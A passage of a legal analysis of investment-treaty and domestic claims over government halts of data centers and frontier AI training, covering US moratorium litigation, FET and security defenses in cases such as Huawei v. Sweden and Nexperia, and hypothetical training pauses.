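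In November about 80 percent of voters approved a city charter amendment that bans building data centers that need more than 25 megawatts. Prologis planned to use 250 megawatts. It sued on November 12, saying it had spent more than $42 million and the city could not lawfully apply the new limit to a permitted and "substantially constructed" project. Giella reports that the city will defend the suit. Lawyers for residents have separately asked the city to revoke the certificate.

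If the certificate is valid, Prologis should have a good chance, because it built in reliance on the kind of approval that Bristolville lacked. The city could still question money that Prologis spent after it knew about the proposed charter change. That spending is harder to describe as good-faith reliance, unless the company had already committed the money under construction contracts.

### Why the developers' positions differ

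| Developer | Approval before the halt | Spending | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristolville, Lordstown | None; draft site plan only | Bought land | Lost in the Ohio Supreme Court |
| DC BLOX, Nashville | Disputed; floor plans filed four days earlier | $23 million for land | Suit dismissed without prejudice; lost before the zoning board |
| Eco TIP, Chatham County | Company claimed vested rights | $11 million | Exempt from the moratorium |
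| Prologis, Trenton | Zoning certificate and later permits | More than $42 million | Lawsuit pending |

Spending helps a company's case mainly when it follows an approval and would be hard to recover, like money spent on the foundations of a building designed for servers. The amount spent does not explain these results well. DC BLOX paid more than twice as much for its land as Eco TIP says it spent on its whole project. But a company that buys land before it has an approval takes the risk that it won't get one, and DC BLOX still owns the land.

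Applying before a rule change can be enough to protect a project where local law provides for it. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planners unanimously approved a data center in November because its developers had applied before the city changed its zoning in October.

A developer can also win without a permit if the government lacked the power to act as it did. Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year pause even though Texas counties usually can't block development. A developer, RCM Hill, sued in federal court for $100 million, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026). The county repealed the pause within about a week and created a new approval procedure, according to the firm's *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026).

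A California court struck down Imperial County's emergency moratorium because the county had too little evidence of an immediate threat (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). The ruling did not give the developer the right to build, since the project still needed a full environmental review and the county said it was preparing a new moratorium. In Hood County, Texas, a judge let officials continue to review two projects whose developers had demanded automatic approval (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*).

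### A foreign-owned data center at four stages

An investment tribunal would look at much the same facts to decide whether the state owes a foreign investor compensation, rather than whether the developer may finish the building.

Suppose a foreign company plans a $3 billion AI data center of about 100 megawatts in a country whose treaty has a free-standing FET clause. Ministers praise the project. The company then signs an agreement that exempts its equipment from tax for fifteen years, gets its permits, builds the center and opens it. At some point parliament bans data centers above 50 megawatts, with immediate effect and no exemptions, because the grid is short of power. The investor's position depends heavily on when the ban takes effect.

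| Stage when the ban arrives | Spent so far | Likely FET claim | Likely damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | $10 million | Very weak | None |
| Incentive agreement signed | $60 million | Weak to uncertain | Probably none; at most some of the costs that followed the agreement |
| Permitted and half built | $900 million | Fairly strong | Costs it can't recover, or the project's market value |
| Operating | $3 billion | Strong, unless there is a real emergency | The center's value before the ban, less what the owner can still sell |

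At the first stage, the company can rely only on political speech, which tribunals have given very little weight. It might still win if officials singled it out or lied about their reasons, but its claim would then rest on that misconduct rather than on the announcement.

The tax agreement makes the second stage harder to judge. The company can argue that the state signed it to bring the project to the country and must have expected the center to open. The state can answer that it promised only to exempt certain equipment from tax and did not promise permission to build. The state's argument is better, for the same reason that the *Crystallex* tribunal did not treat a mining contract as a guarantee of the permits. The result would change if parliament let the center operate but canceled the exemption after eight years. That would break the state's promise, and the company could claim the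 tax it had to pay.

Once the company has its permits and starts to build, it can point to an official decision about its own project and to money it spent because of that decision. A tribunal would give some weight to a real shortage of electricity, but the government would have to explain why it could not exempt unfinished projects or give them time to reduce their power use.

*Bear Creek v. Peru* (2017) is a useful comparison. After sustained protests, Peru revoked the decree that allowed a Canadian company's silver project, and the tribunal found indirect expropriation. It awarded only about $18 million of the more than $500 million the company had claimed, because the mine was far from certain to open.

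Damages could be much higher for an operating center, which no longer has that uncertainty. The ban in this example would force it to close or cut its power use by half. The government would have a much better defense if it gave the owner ten years to adjust, especially since AI chips lose value quickly and the owner might recover much of their cost before the deadline. If the government only refused permission for a second building, the owner would usually have no claim.

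Quinn Emanuel is only partly right that data centers are unusually exposed because their owners can't move them, since the chips can be moved or sold. If $2 billion of the $3 billion went on chips and the owner could recover $1.2 billion by selling or moving them, it would keep 40 percent of its investment. That would weaken an expropriation claim and leave the company more dependent on FET.

Often one company owns the building and another owns the chips. The landlord might lose almost everything, while its tenant could move the servers to another country. Each company would need a treaty that covers it and would have to prove that it relied on the government's assurances. An assurance to the landlord that it could build would not necessarily protect a tenant that signed a lease two years later.

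These estimates apply to old-style treaties. Under a clause limited to the minimum standard of treatment, the half-built project's claim would be uncertain rather than fairly strong.

### Why there is no known treaty claim yet

Neither Quinn Emanuel nor White & Case, in *Server wars*, names a treaty claim over a halted data center. The data center arbitrations White & Case lists are commercial disputes, such as one over a services contract with IBM. The closest treaty case Quinn Emanuel mentions is Huawei's claim against Sweden, which excluded the company's equipment from its 5G networks on security grounds. An investor could still be preparing a treaty claim over a halted data center and could have sent the government a confidential notice of dispute.

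Treaty coverage explains part of the gap. Many of the known halts are in the United States, and American developers such as DC BLOX and Prologis can't bring treaty claims against their own country. The United States has no investment treaty with Britain, Germany or Japan that would let their companies sue it, and Canadian investors lost the right to sue over new disputes when USMCA replaced NAFTA. A data center owner from Singapore or South Korea could bring a claim, because both countries have trade agreements with the United States that allow it. But those agreements tie FET to the minimum standard, so the investor would face the stricter test.

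Ireland is also difficult to sue because it has no bilateral investment treaty in force. The American technology companies that own many of Dublin's data centers would have had trouble finding a treaty to sue under, even if the freeze had been unfair to them.

### What the law firms predict

Several law firms expect claims anyway. White & Case warned in 2025 that governments might withdraw incentives for data centers and the energy projects that supply them, as Spain and Italy did with renewable energy. Pinsent Masons' *Navigating Asia-Pacific data centre disputes in the age of digital infrastructure* predicts more arbitration in that region, though not specifically against governments. Quinn Emanuel, which gives the fullest argument, sees a familiar pattern in which governments compete for investment, companies commit money they can't easily recover, and public priorities then change.

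These firms would earn fees from the disputes they predict. White & Case and Quinn Emanuel also recommend arranging a project's ownership early so that a treaty covers it, which is a service they can sell. That doesn't make their legal analysis wrong, and Quinn Emanuel concedes that promotional statements and favorable laws "ordinarily provide a weaker foundation" than individual assurances. It also distinguishes an even-handed pause, supported by evidence, from a decision to reverse one project's permit. These distinctions would rule out claims over many of the halts so far, which mostly affected projects without final approval.

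A government defending a claim could use Quinn Emanuel's figures against the investor. The firm counts 188 opposition groups in 40 American states, more than fifty local moratoria, and over 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026. A company that bought a site in the summer of 2026 can hardly claim that a restriction was a surprise. Like Methanex, it entered a market knowing that governments were considering limits. The government could add that it has to protect households from power shortages, and that a company investing billions has enough bargaining power to ask for a stabilization clause.

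This defense is weaker against claims over older projects. According to a count cited by Quinn Emanuel, local opposition canceled six American projects in 2024 and 25 in 2025, so a developer that committed its money in 2023 had much less warning. Public controversy also does not cancel a permit. If a city issues a certificate during a controversy and then lets the company build for a year, the controversy may be why the company sought formal approval before building.

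States therefore have the better case before a project is permitted, but investors usually do once they have built in reliance on a valid permit. Governments can avoid many of the stronger claims by exempting such projects from a ban. Lordstown's original ban exempted existing data centers and those already under construction. The drawback for residents is that the exemption may cover the project that led them to demand the ban.

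## Could AI developers claim if frontier training were halted?

No government has yet halted frontier training, which means training an AI model at or near the largest scale of computing then in use. Cities usually stop a data center by refusing or revoking a permit, but a government that halted frontier training would have no permit to revoke, because no major jurisdiction licenses such training. A developer would instead have to base its claim on what officials had said and on the money it had spent while training was legal.

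### Why the new AI laws are not permits

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to supervising training. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, but it does not need the Commission's approval to train the model. The Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a model from the European market, but this power covers only what the developer offers there.

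The American state laws rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

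New York has also opened registration for large developers. Registration identifies these developers to the state, but the state does not decide which models they may train, as it would under a licensing system. Similarly, a clean audit in Illinois will not authorize a developer to train its next model.

China controls the release of models more tightly. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public generally needs a security assessment and has to register its algorithm, but these rules do not cover models it develops and does not release to the public. Some foreign buyers of advanced AI chips need an American export license, which may be the closest thing to a license to train. But that license covers the shipment of the chips, and a promise by the US government would not bind the country where the buyer uses them.

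Unlike a permit holder, a developer that has complied with all of these laws cannot show that an official considered its project and allowed it.

### Is the freedom to train enough?

States can argue that a legislature has made no promise about an activity it has not yet regulated. Lone Pine held valid exploration permits and still lost its claim after Quebec revoked them, so a developer with no permit would seem to be in a weaker position.

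Sweden has made a similar argument in *Huawei v. Sweden*, an ICSID case over the Chinese company's exclusion from 5G mobile networks. According to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023), Sweden objected that Huawei had not shown a protected investment or any authorization for 5G. Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023) reports that the tribunal declined to decide Sweden's objections separately because they were intertwined with the merits.

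Developers can reply that governments have actively encouraged them. Ministers have invited them in, offered tax breaks for their data centers and watched them spend billions. Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in July 2025, which is more specific than a speech because it names one company, but it is expressly non-binding. Developers can also argue that most lawful businesses never need a special license, so a treaty that protected only licensed activities would give those businesses less protection than a licensed one such as a casino.

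A claim by Uber might have tested part of this argument. Uber notified Colombia of a treaty dispute after the authorities banned its ride-hailing service. But a Colombian court revoked the ban a few months later, and Lightfoot and colleagues found no sign that Uber registered a claim.

The reply shows that a developer can bring a claim without a license, but not that it could expect training to stay legal. Officials can welcome an industry and let it grow without promising never to restrict it. A developer can more reasonably expect honest treatment. Suppose a ministry had already decided on a halt but, the week before the halt, urged a company to start a $1 billion training run. The company would have a good claim for the wasted money, because officials had encouraged that particular spending while hiding the planned halt.

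### How much warning have developers had?

A state defending a halt would argue, as the United States did successfully in *Methanex*, that the investor knew what kind of industry it was entering. It could cite the developers' own statements. In February 2023 OpenAI wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. In May its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that the government consider licensing the most capable models. That month the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

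Later warnings have been starker. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). This was a personal estimate, and Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also called on November 30, 2026 for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

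In partial reply, developers could fairly argue that investors could not predict from warnings about AI's dangers that a particular country would ban training in a particular year. The same governments were also promoting data centers. The new laws support the developers to some extent, because legislatures that had heard the warnings chose to require disclosure and audits rather than impose a ban. A company could reasonably have concluded that these laws were the regulation everyone had been expecting.

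The state's argument is still better, mainly because of when the companies spent their money. Frontier developers replace their chips every few years, and each generation of models has tended to cost more than the last. Most of the money at stake in a 2027 halt would therefore have been spent in 2025 or later, when the warnings were public and legislatures were already passing laws. The Argentine gas companies could at least argue that they had invested years before the crisis. But the warnings do not make an unfair halt foreseeable, such as one that stops a foreign company's training run and lets a local competitor finish the same work.

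Using a developer's safety warnings against it might also discourage companies from publishing them. This drawback is probably small here, because so much of the evidence about AI risk is public that a company that had published no warnings would still have trouble claiming that a halt surprised it.

### Who has a treaty?

American companies do much of the world's frontier training, mostly in the United States, and they have no treaty claim against their own government. When the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply risk in February 2026, Anthropic sued in American courts (the litigation is cited in White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*). A developer seeking compensation in those courts for a temporary halt would have to address *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically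 a taking of property.

Foreign investors depend on their nationality. The table shows whether each investor has a treaty that allows arbitration, not whether it would win.

| Investor | State that halts training | Treaty claim |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | United States | None |
| Japanese or Emirati shareholder in an American developer | United States | None |
| Korean or Singaporean shareholder in an American developer | United States | Possible, under the minimum standard |
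| American developer | Britain, Ireland or Japan | None under an American treaty |
| American developer | Poland or Argentina | Possible |
| Chinese developer | United States | None |
| Chinese developer | Britain | Only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation |
| Chinese developer | Netherlands or Sweden | Possible |

SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, is Japanese, and no treaty lets Japanese investors sue the United States. GIC of Singapore and SK Telecom of South Korea have both invested in Anthropic and might be able to sue under a treaty. But a shareholder with a small stake would have to prove a loss of its own, and the United States argues that its treaties do not let minority shareholders recover losses that the company itself suffered.

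The Korean agreement also lets each state take measures that it "considers necessary" for its essential security, and a footnote requires tribunals to accept this exception whenever a state invokes it. If the United States halted training on security grounds, SK Telecom's claim would probably fail.

Some countries have investment treaties with China that give Chinese companies very little access to arbitration. Saliba (2024), in *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors*, lists China's treaties with Britain, Japan and Saudi Arabia among those that limit arbitration to disputes over the amount of compensation for an expropriation. He also suggests that TikTok may have fought its American ban in national courts because China and the United States have no investment treaty.

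An overseas subsidiary does not solve the problem for American developers. Suppose a developer trains its models in Texas and sells them through a German subsidiary. If the United States halted training, the subsidiary would lose sales, but its offices and contracts would be in Germany. The tribunal in *Bayview v. Mexico* (2007) held that NAFTA did not protect investments located wholly in the investor's own country merely because another state's measures affected them.

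The developer could instead move its American business under a holding company in a country with a suitable treaty. Saliba warns that tribunals may treat this as an abuse if the company restructures when the dispute is reasonably foreseeable. General talk about AI risk probably doesn't make a dispute foreseeable, but a published bill to halt training might, so a developer that waits until a halt looks likely may be too late to gain treaty protection. Treaties also often let a state refuse protection to a foreign company that has no real business in its supposed home country.

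Lenders can qualify too. The 2008 treaty between the United States and Rwanda, which Lightfoot and colleagues reproduce, expressly includes loans and bonds in its definition of an investment. A bank would still have to show that its loan had the characteristics of an investment, such as risk, and was made in the host state's territory.

### Huawei, Nexperia and the security defense

A government that halted frontier training would probably cite national security among its reasons. How much this would help it defend against a claim depends on the treaty, and arbitrators have only begun to address the question in technology cases.

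*Huawei v. Sweden* is the most important case to follow. In 2020 Sweden set conditions for bidders in its 5G auction that named Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, as quoted in Huawei's *Request for Arbitration*. Huawei says bidders could not use its equipment for 5G and had to phase it out of older networks by 2025. It claims 5.2 billion Swedish kronor, about $569 million, for unfair treatment, discrimination and indirect expropriation. Sweden appointed Zachary Douglas, the lawyer who criticized the *Tecmed* standard, to the tribunal.

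The tribunal held its hearing from November 25 to December 5, 2024, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024). UNCTAD's *Sweden* still lists the case as pending, and no award appears to be public two years later.

Huawei's claim covers both a ban on new 5G equipment and an order to remove equipment that already works, and a tribunal could treat the two differently. The ban deprived the company of future sales, much as a halt on training would prevent a developer from building its next model. The removal order is harsher. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear removal* (Xu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Copenhagen court ordered Denmark to pay the network operator TDC NET about $12 million for having to remove Huawei equipment. The court thought the order went beyond regulation. This was a national case, not a treaty claim, but it suggests that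 a government would take a greater legal risk by ordering a developer to delete an existing model than by stopping it from training a new one.

#### *Devas* and *Deutsche Telekom*

Two tribunals have already disagreed about one security decision. Devas, an Indian company, had agreed to lease satellite spectrum from Antrix, a state-owned Indian company. The government had the agreement annulled, saying it needed the spectrum for security purposes. Devas's Mauritian shareholders sued under one treaty, and Deutsche Telekom, a German shareholder, under another.

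White & Case explains that the *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal rejected India's security defense, while the *Devas* tribunal accepted it in part, attributing 60 percent of the decision to essential security interests and reducing the damages accordingly. The treaties' wording partly explains the difference. The Mauritian treaty covered measures "directed to" protecting essential security, while the German one covered them only to the extent "necessary", which is harder to prove.

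A government could easily have several motives for halting training, such as concern about cyberattacks, electricity prices and an election. Suppose the halt cost an investor $500 million. If a tribunal followed *Devas* and attributed the same 60 percent of the halt to security, the state would pay for the other 40 percent, or $200 million. A tribunal that followed *Deutsche Telekom* would ask whether security required the halt, and could order the state to pay the whole amount if it did not. Under a clause like the Korean one, the state would pay nothing.

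Dividing a decision into percentages is less precise than it looks, because officials rarely record how much each reason mattered. But it means a tribunal does not have to either ignore a real security concern or excuse everything the state did alongside it.

A tribunal may hesitate to second-guess a security decision even without relying on a treaty exception. White & Case cites *Global Telecom v. Canada* (2020), in which the tribunal showed considerable deference to Canada's decision, on security grounds, not to let a foreign investor take voting control of a telecom company.

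#### Nexperia and an old emergency law

The Netherlands may face a larger claim over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker that the Chinese company Wingtech has owned since 2019. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister issued an order under a 1952 emergency law, taking the power to block or reverse the company's decisions because the minister feared that production and know-how would move to China. An Amsterdam court separately imposed measures on the company's management. The minister suspended the September order in November 2025.

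Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* argues that a reasonable investor could probably have foreseen the use of the emergency law, because it was in force when Wingtech invested. It also argues that the minister stretched a law meant for war and similar emergencies, but calls it doubtful that this was bad enough to breach FET. If the first point is right, it would help almost any government that halted frontier training, since most countries have some broad emergency law. But the argument is too broad, because knowing that an emergency law exists is very different from knowing that officials will apply it to ordinary chips in peacetime, or to a training run. How officials had used the law before should count for more than its date.

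The treaty between China and the Netherlands has no security exception, so the Netherlands might have to rely on necessity, a defense in general international law. It would need to show a grave and imminent danger that it could avert in no other way. Lightfoot and colleagues think states will seldom manage this for technology regulation, because a less restrictive measure is usually available. A government that halted training might face the same difficulty if it could have required testing or better security instead. Its better defense would be to argue that the halt was reasonable regulation and never breached the treaty.

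Wingtech has not won anything yet. In May 2026 it said it intended to start arbitration for about $8 billion, according to IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* (2026). Legal experts quoted in Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* doubted that it would recover the full amount. Nexperia has since sued Wingtech, its parent, for what Nexperia says are $2 billion in damages, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

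### What the BIICL and Cooley study expects

In a study for the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) and the law firm Cooley, Lightfoot and colleagues expect more treaty claims from technology companies, but they do not think states will lose AI cases easily. In their view, tribunals may accept that a state can limit or prohibit a technology on legitimate grounds, including where its risks are untested or need more investigation before wider use. They think claims against such measures would be unlikely to succeed.

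They think a claim would have much better prospects if a state restricts a foreign company to protect a domestic one, or acts suddenly and arbitrarily. They write that new rules a government introduces quickly and aims at a few companies are "fertile ground" for claims.

Frontier training is hard to place in this scheme. A halt to investigate untested risks looks like the kind of measure that, according to the study, states are likely to defend successfully. But only a few companies in the world train at that scale, so almost any halt will be narrowly targeted, and a government worried about the next model may act quickly. The small number of companies affected should not by itself count against the state, and how officials chose the threshold is a better test. If the largest domestic developer trains with 9 × 10²⁵ calculations and the only foreign one with 2 × 10²⁶, a limit of 10²⁶ would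 stop only the foreign developer and needs a technical explanation.

The study's examples of restrictions a state could defend, such as limits on internet-connected buses and home robots, also concern products already in use. A state that halts training acts before the product exists, so it may have less evidence of harm. The state can argue that if the danger comes from the finished model, waiting for evidence would defeat the purpose of the halt.

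### A twelve-month pause

Suppose a country bans training runs above 10²⁶ calculations for twelve months, with immediate effect, while its safety institute tests ways of controlling the next generation of models. The ban applies to everyone, but companies may still train smaller models and run existing ones. The government publishes its reasons. Its investment treaties have a free-standing FET clause and no security exception.

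#### The data center owner

A foreign company owns a $4 billion data center in that country. It has a signed agreement that exempts its equipment from tax for ten years if it invests a set amount and provides a set number of jobs. The center's revenue is $600 million a year, including $360 million from frontier training. During the pause, its customers use most of the training capacity to run existing models, and revenue falls to $480 million.

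The owner loses $120 million, or 3 percent of the center's cost, so it has no realistic expropriation claim. Lightfoot and colleagues doubt that even completely blocking a website for a short, defined period would be an expropriation. The twelve-month halt is much longer than the one-week block they discuss, but the data center stays open throughout.

The owner's FET claim is also weak. The state is still providing the tax relief it promised, and it did not promise in the agreement that customers could train models of any size. The result could change if the agreement had required the owner to build a center specifically for frontier training, because the state would then have stopped an activity it had asked for. The owner would also have a good claim if the pause made it miss its jobs target and the state canceled the tax relief for that reason.

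The data center's owner might lose nothing, because many leases make the tenant pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Under such a lease, the AI developer, as the tenant, bears most of the cost.

#### The developer

A foreign-owned developer is two months into a four-month training run when the government pauses frontier training. It has no agreement with the state and can point only to speeches in which ministers called the country the best place in the world to build AI. The pause delays its next model by at least a year, and competitors abroad may overtake it.

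This could be the largest loss, but the developer has the weakest basis for a claim. The speeches named no company, project or period, and the industry had plenty of warning. The developer keeps its staff, chips and existing models. It probably has not wasted the first two months either, because developers save copies of a model during training and can usually resume from the latest one.

A developer's best argument is that the state should have let it finish a training run already under way. Tribunals often favor transition periods, and closing a coal plant in ten years instead of tomorrow still reduces emissions. But if the government let the developer finish, the model would exist before the government had prepared for it. That is a good reason to refuse a transition period, provided the government can explain why a model of that size worried it.

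#### The lender

A foreign bank has lent the data center's owner $2.5 billion at 6 percent, repayable over fifteen years, so the owner pays it about $257 million a year. During the pause, the center's annual income after running costs falls from $420 million to $300 million. That is still about 1.2 times the annual loan payments, down from 1.6. The bank's loan is riskier, but the bank has not lost any money, and the state made it no promises.

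A lender to the developer is more exposed, since a company with no new model may run short of cash. If the developer defaulted, the lender would have to show that the pause caused the default and that the state had treated the lender itself unfairly. A letter from the finance ministry to the lender, confirming that the project could go ahead, would greatly strengthen its claim. Without one, the lender took an ordinary business risk, which its interest rate presumably reflected.

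| Claimant | What the state gave it | Loss from the pause | FET claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center owner | Ten years of tax relief | About $120 million, or less if tenants must keep paying | Weak while the tax relief continues |
| Developer | Ministers' speeches | At least a year's delay to its next model | Weak |
| Lender to the data center | Nothing | None while the owner pays | Very weak |
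| Lender to the developer | Nothing | Possibly large if the developer defaults | Very weak |

#### If the pause continues

All of these claims would become stronger if the government extended the pause without doing the work that was supposed to end it. Canada had to compensate Windstream for much the same failure by Ontario, even under NAFTA's standard, which is harder for investors to meet. If the safety institute never received the money for its tests, the government could no longer say it was waiting for their results. Meanwhile, the developer's chips would lose value, and the developer would not know whether to keep its staff or move them abroad.

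An extension based on completed tests would be much easier to defend. The institute might find, for example, that none of its methods could reliably control models above the threshold. The developer would then face a longer halt but have a weaker claim, because the government had done what it said it would do and now had a stronger reason for the halt than when it began.
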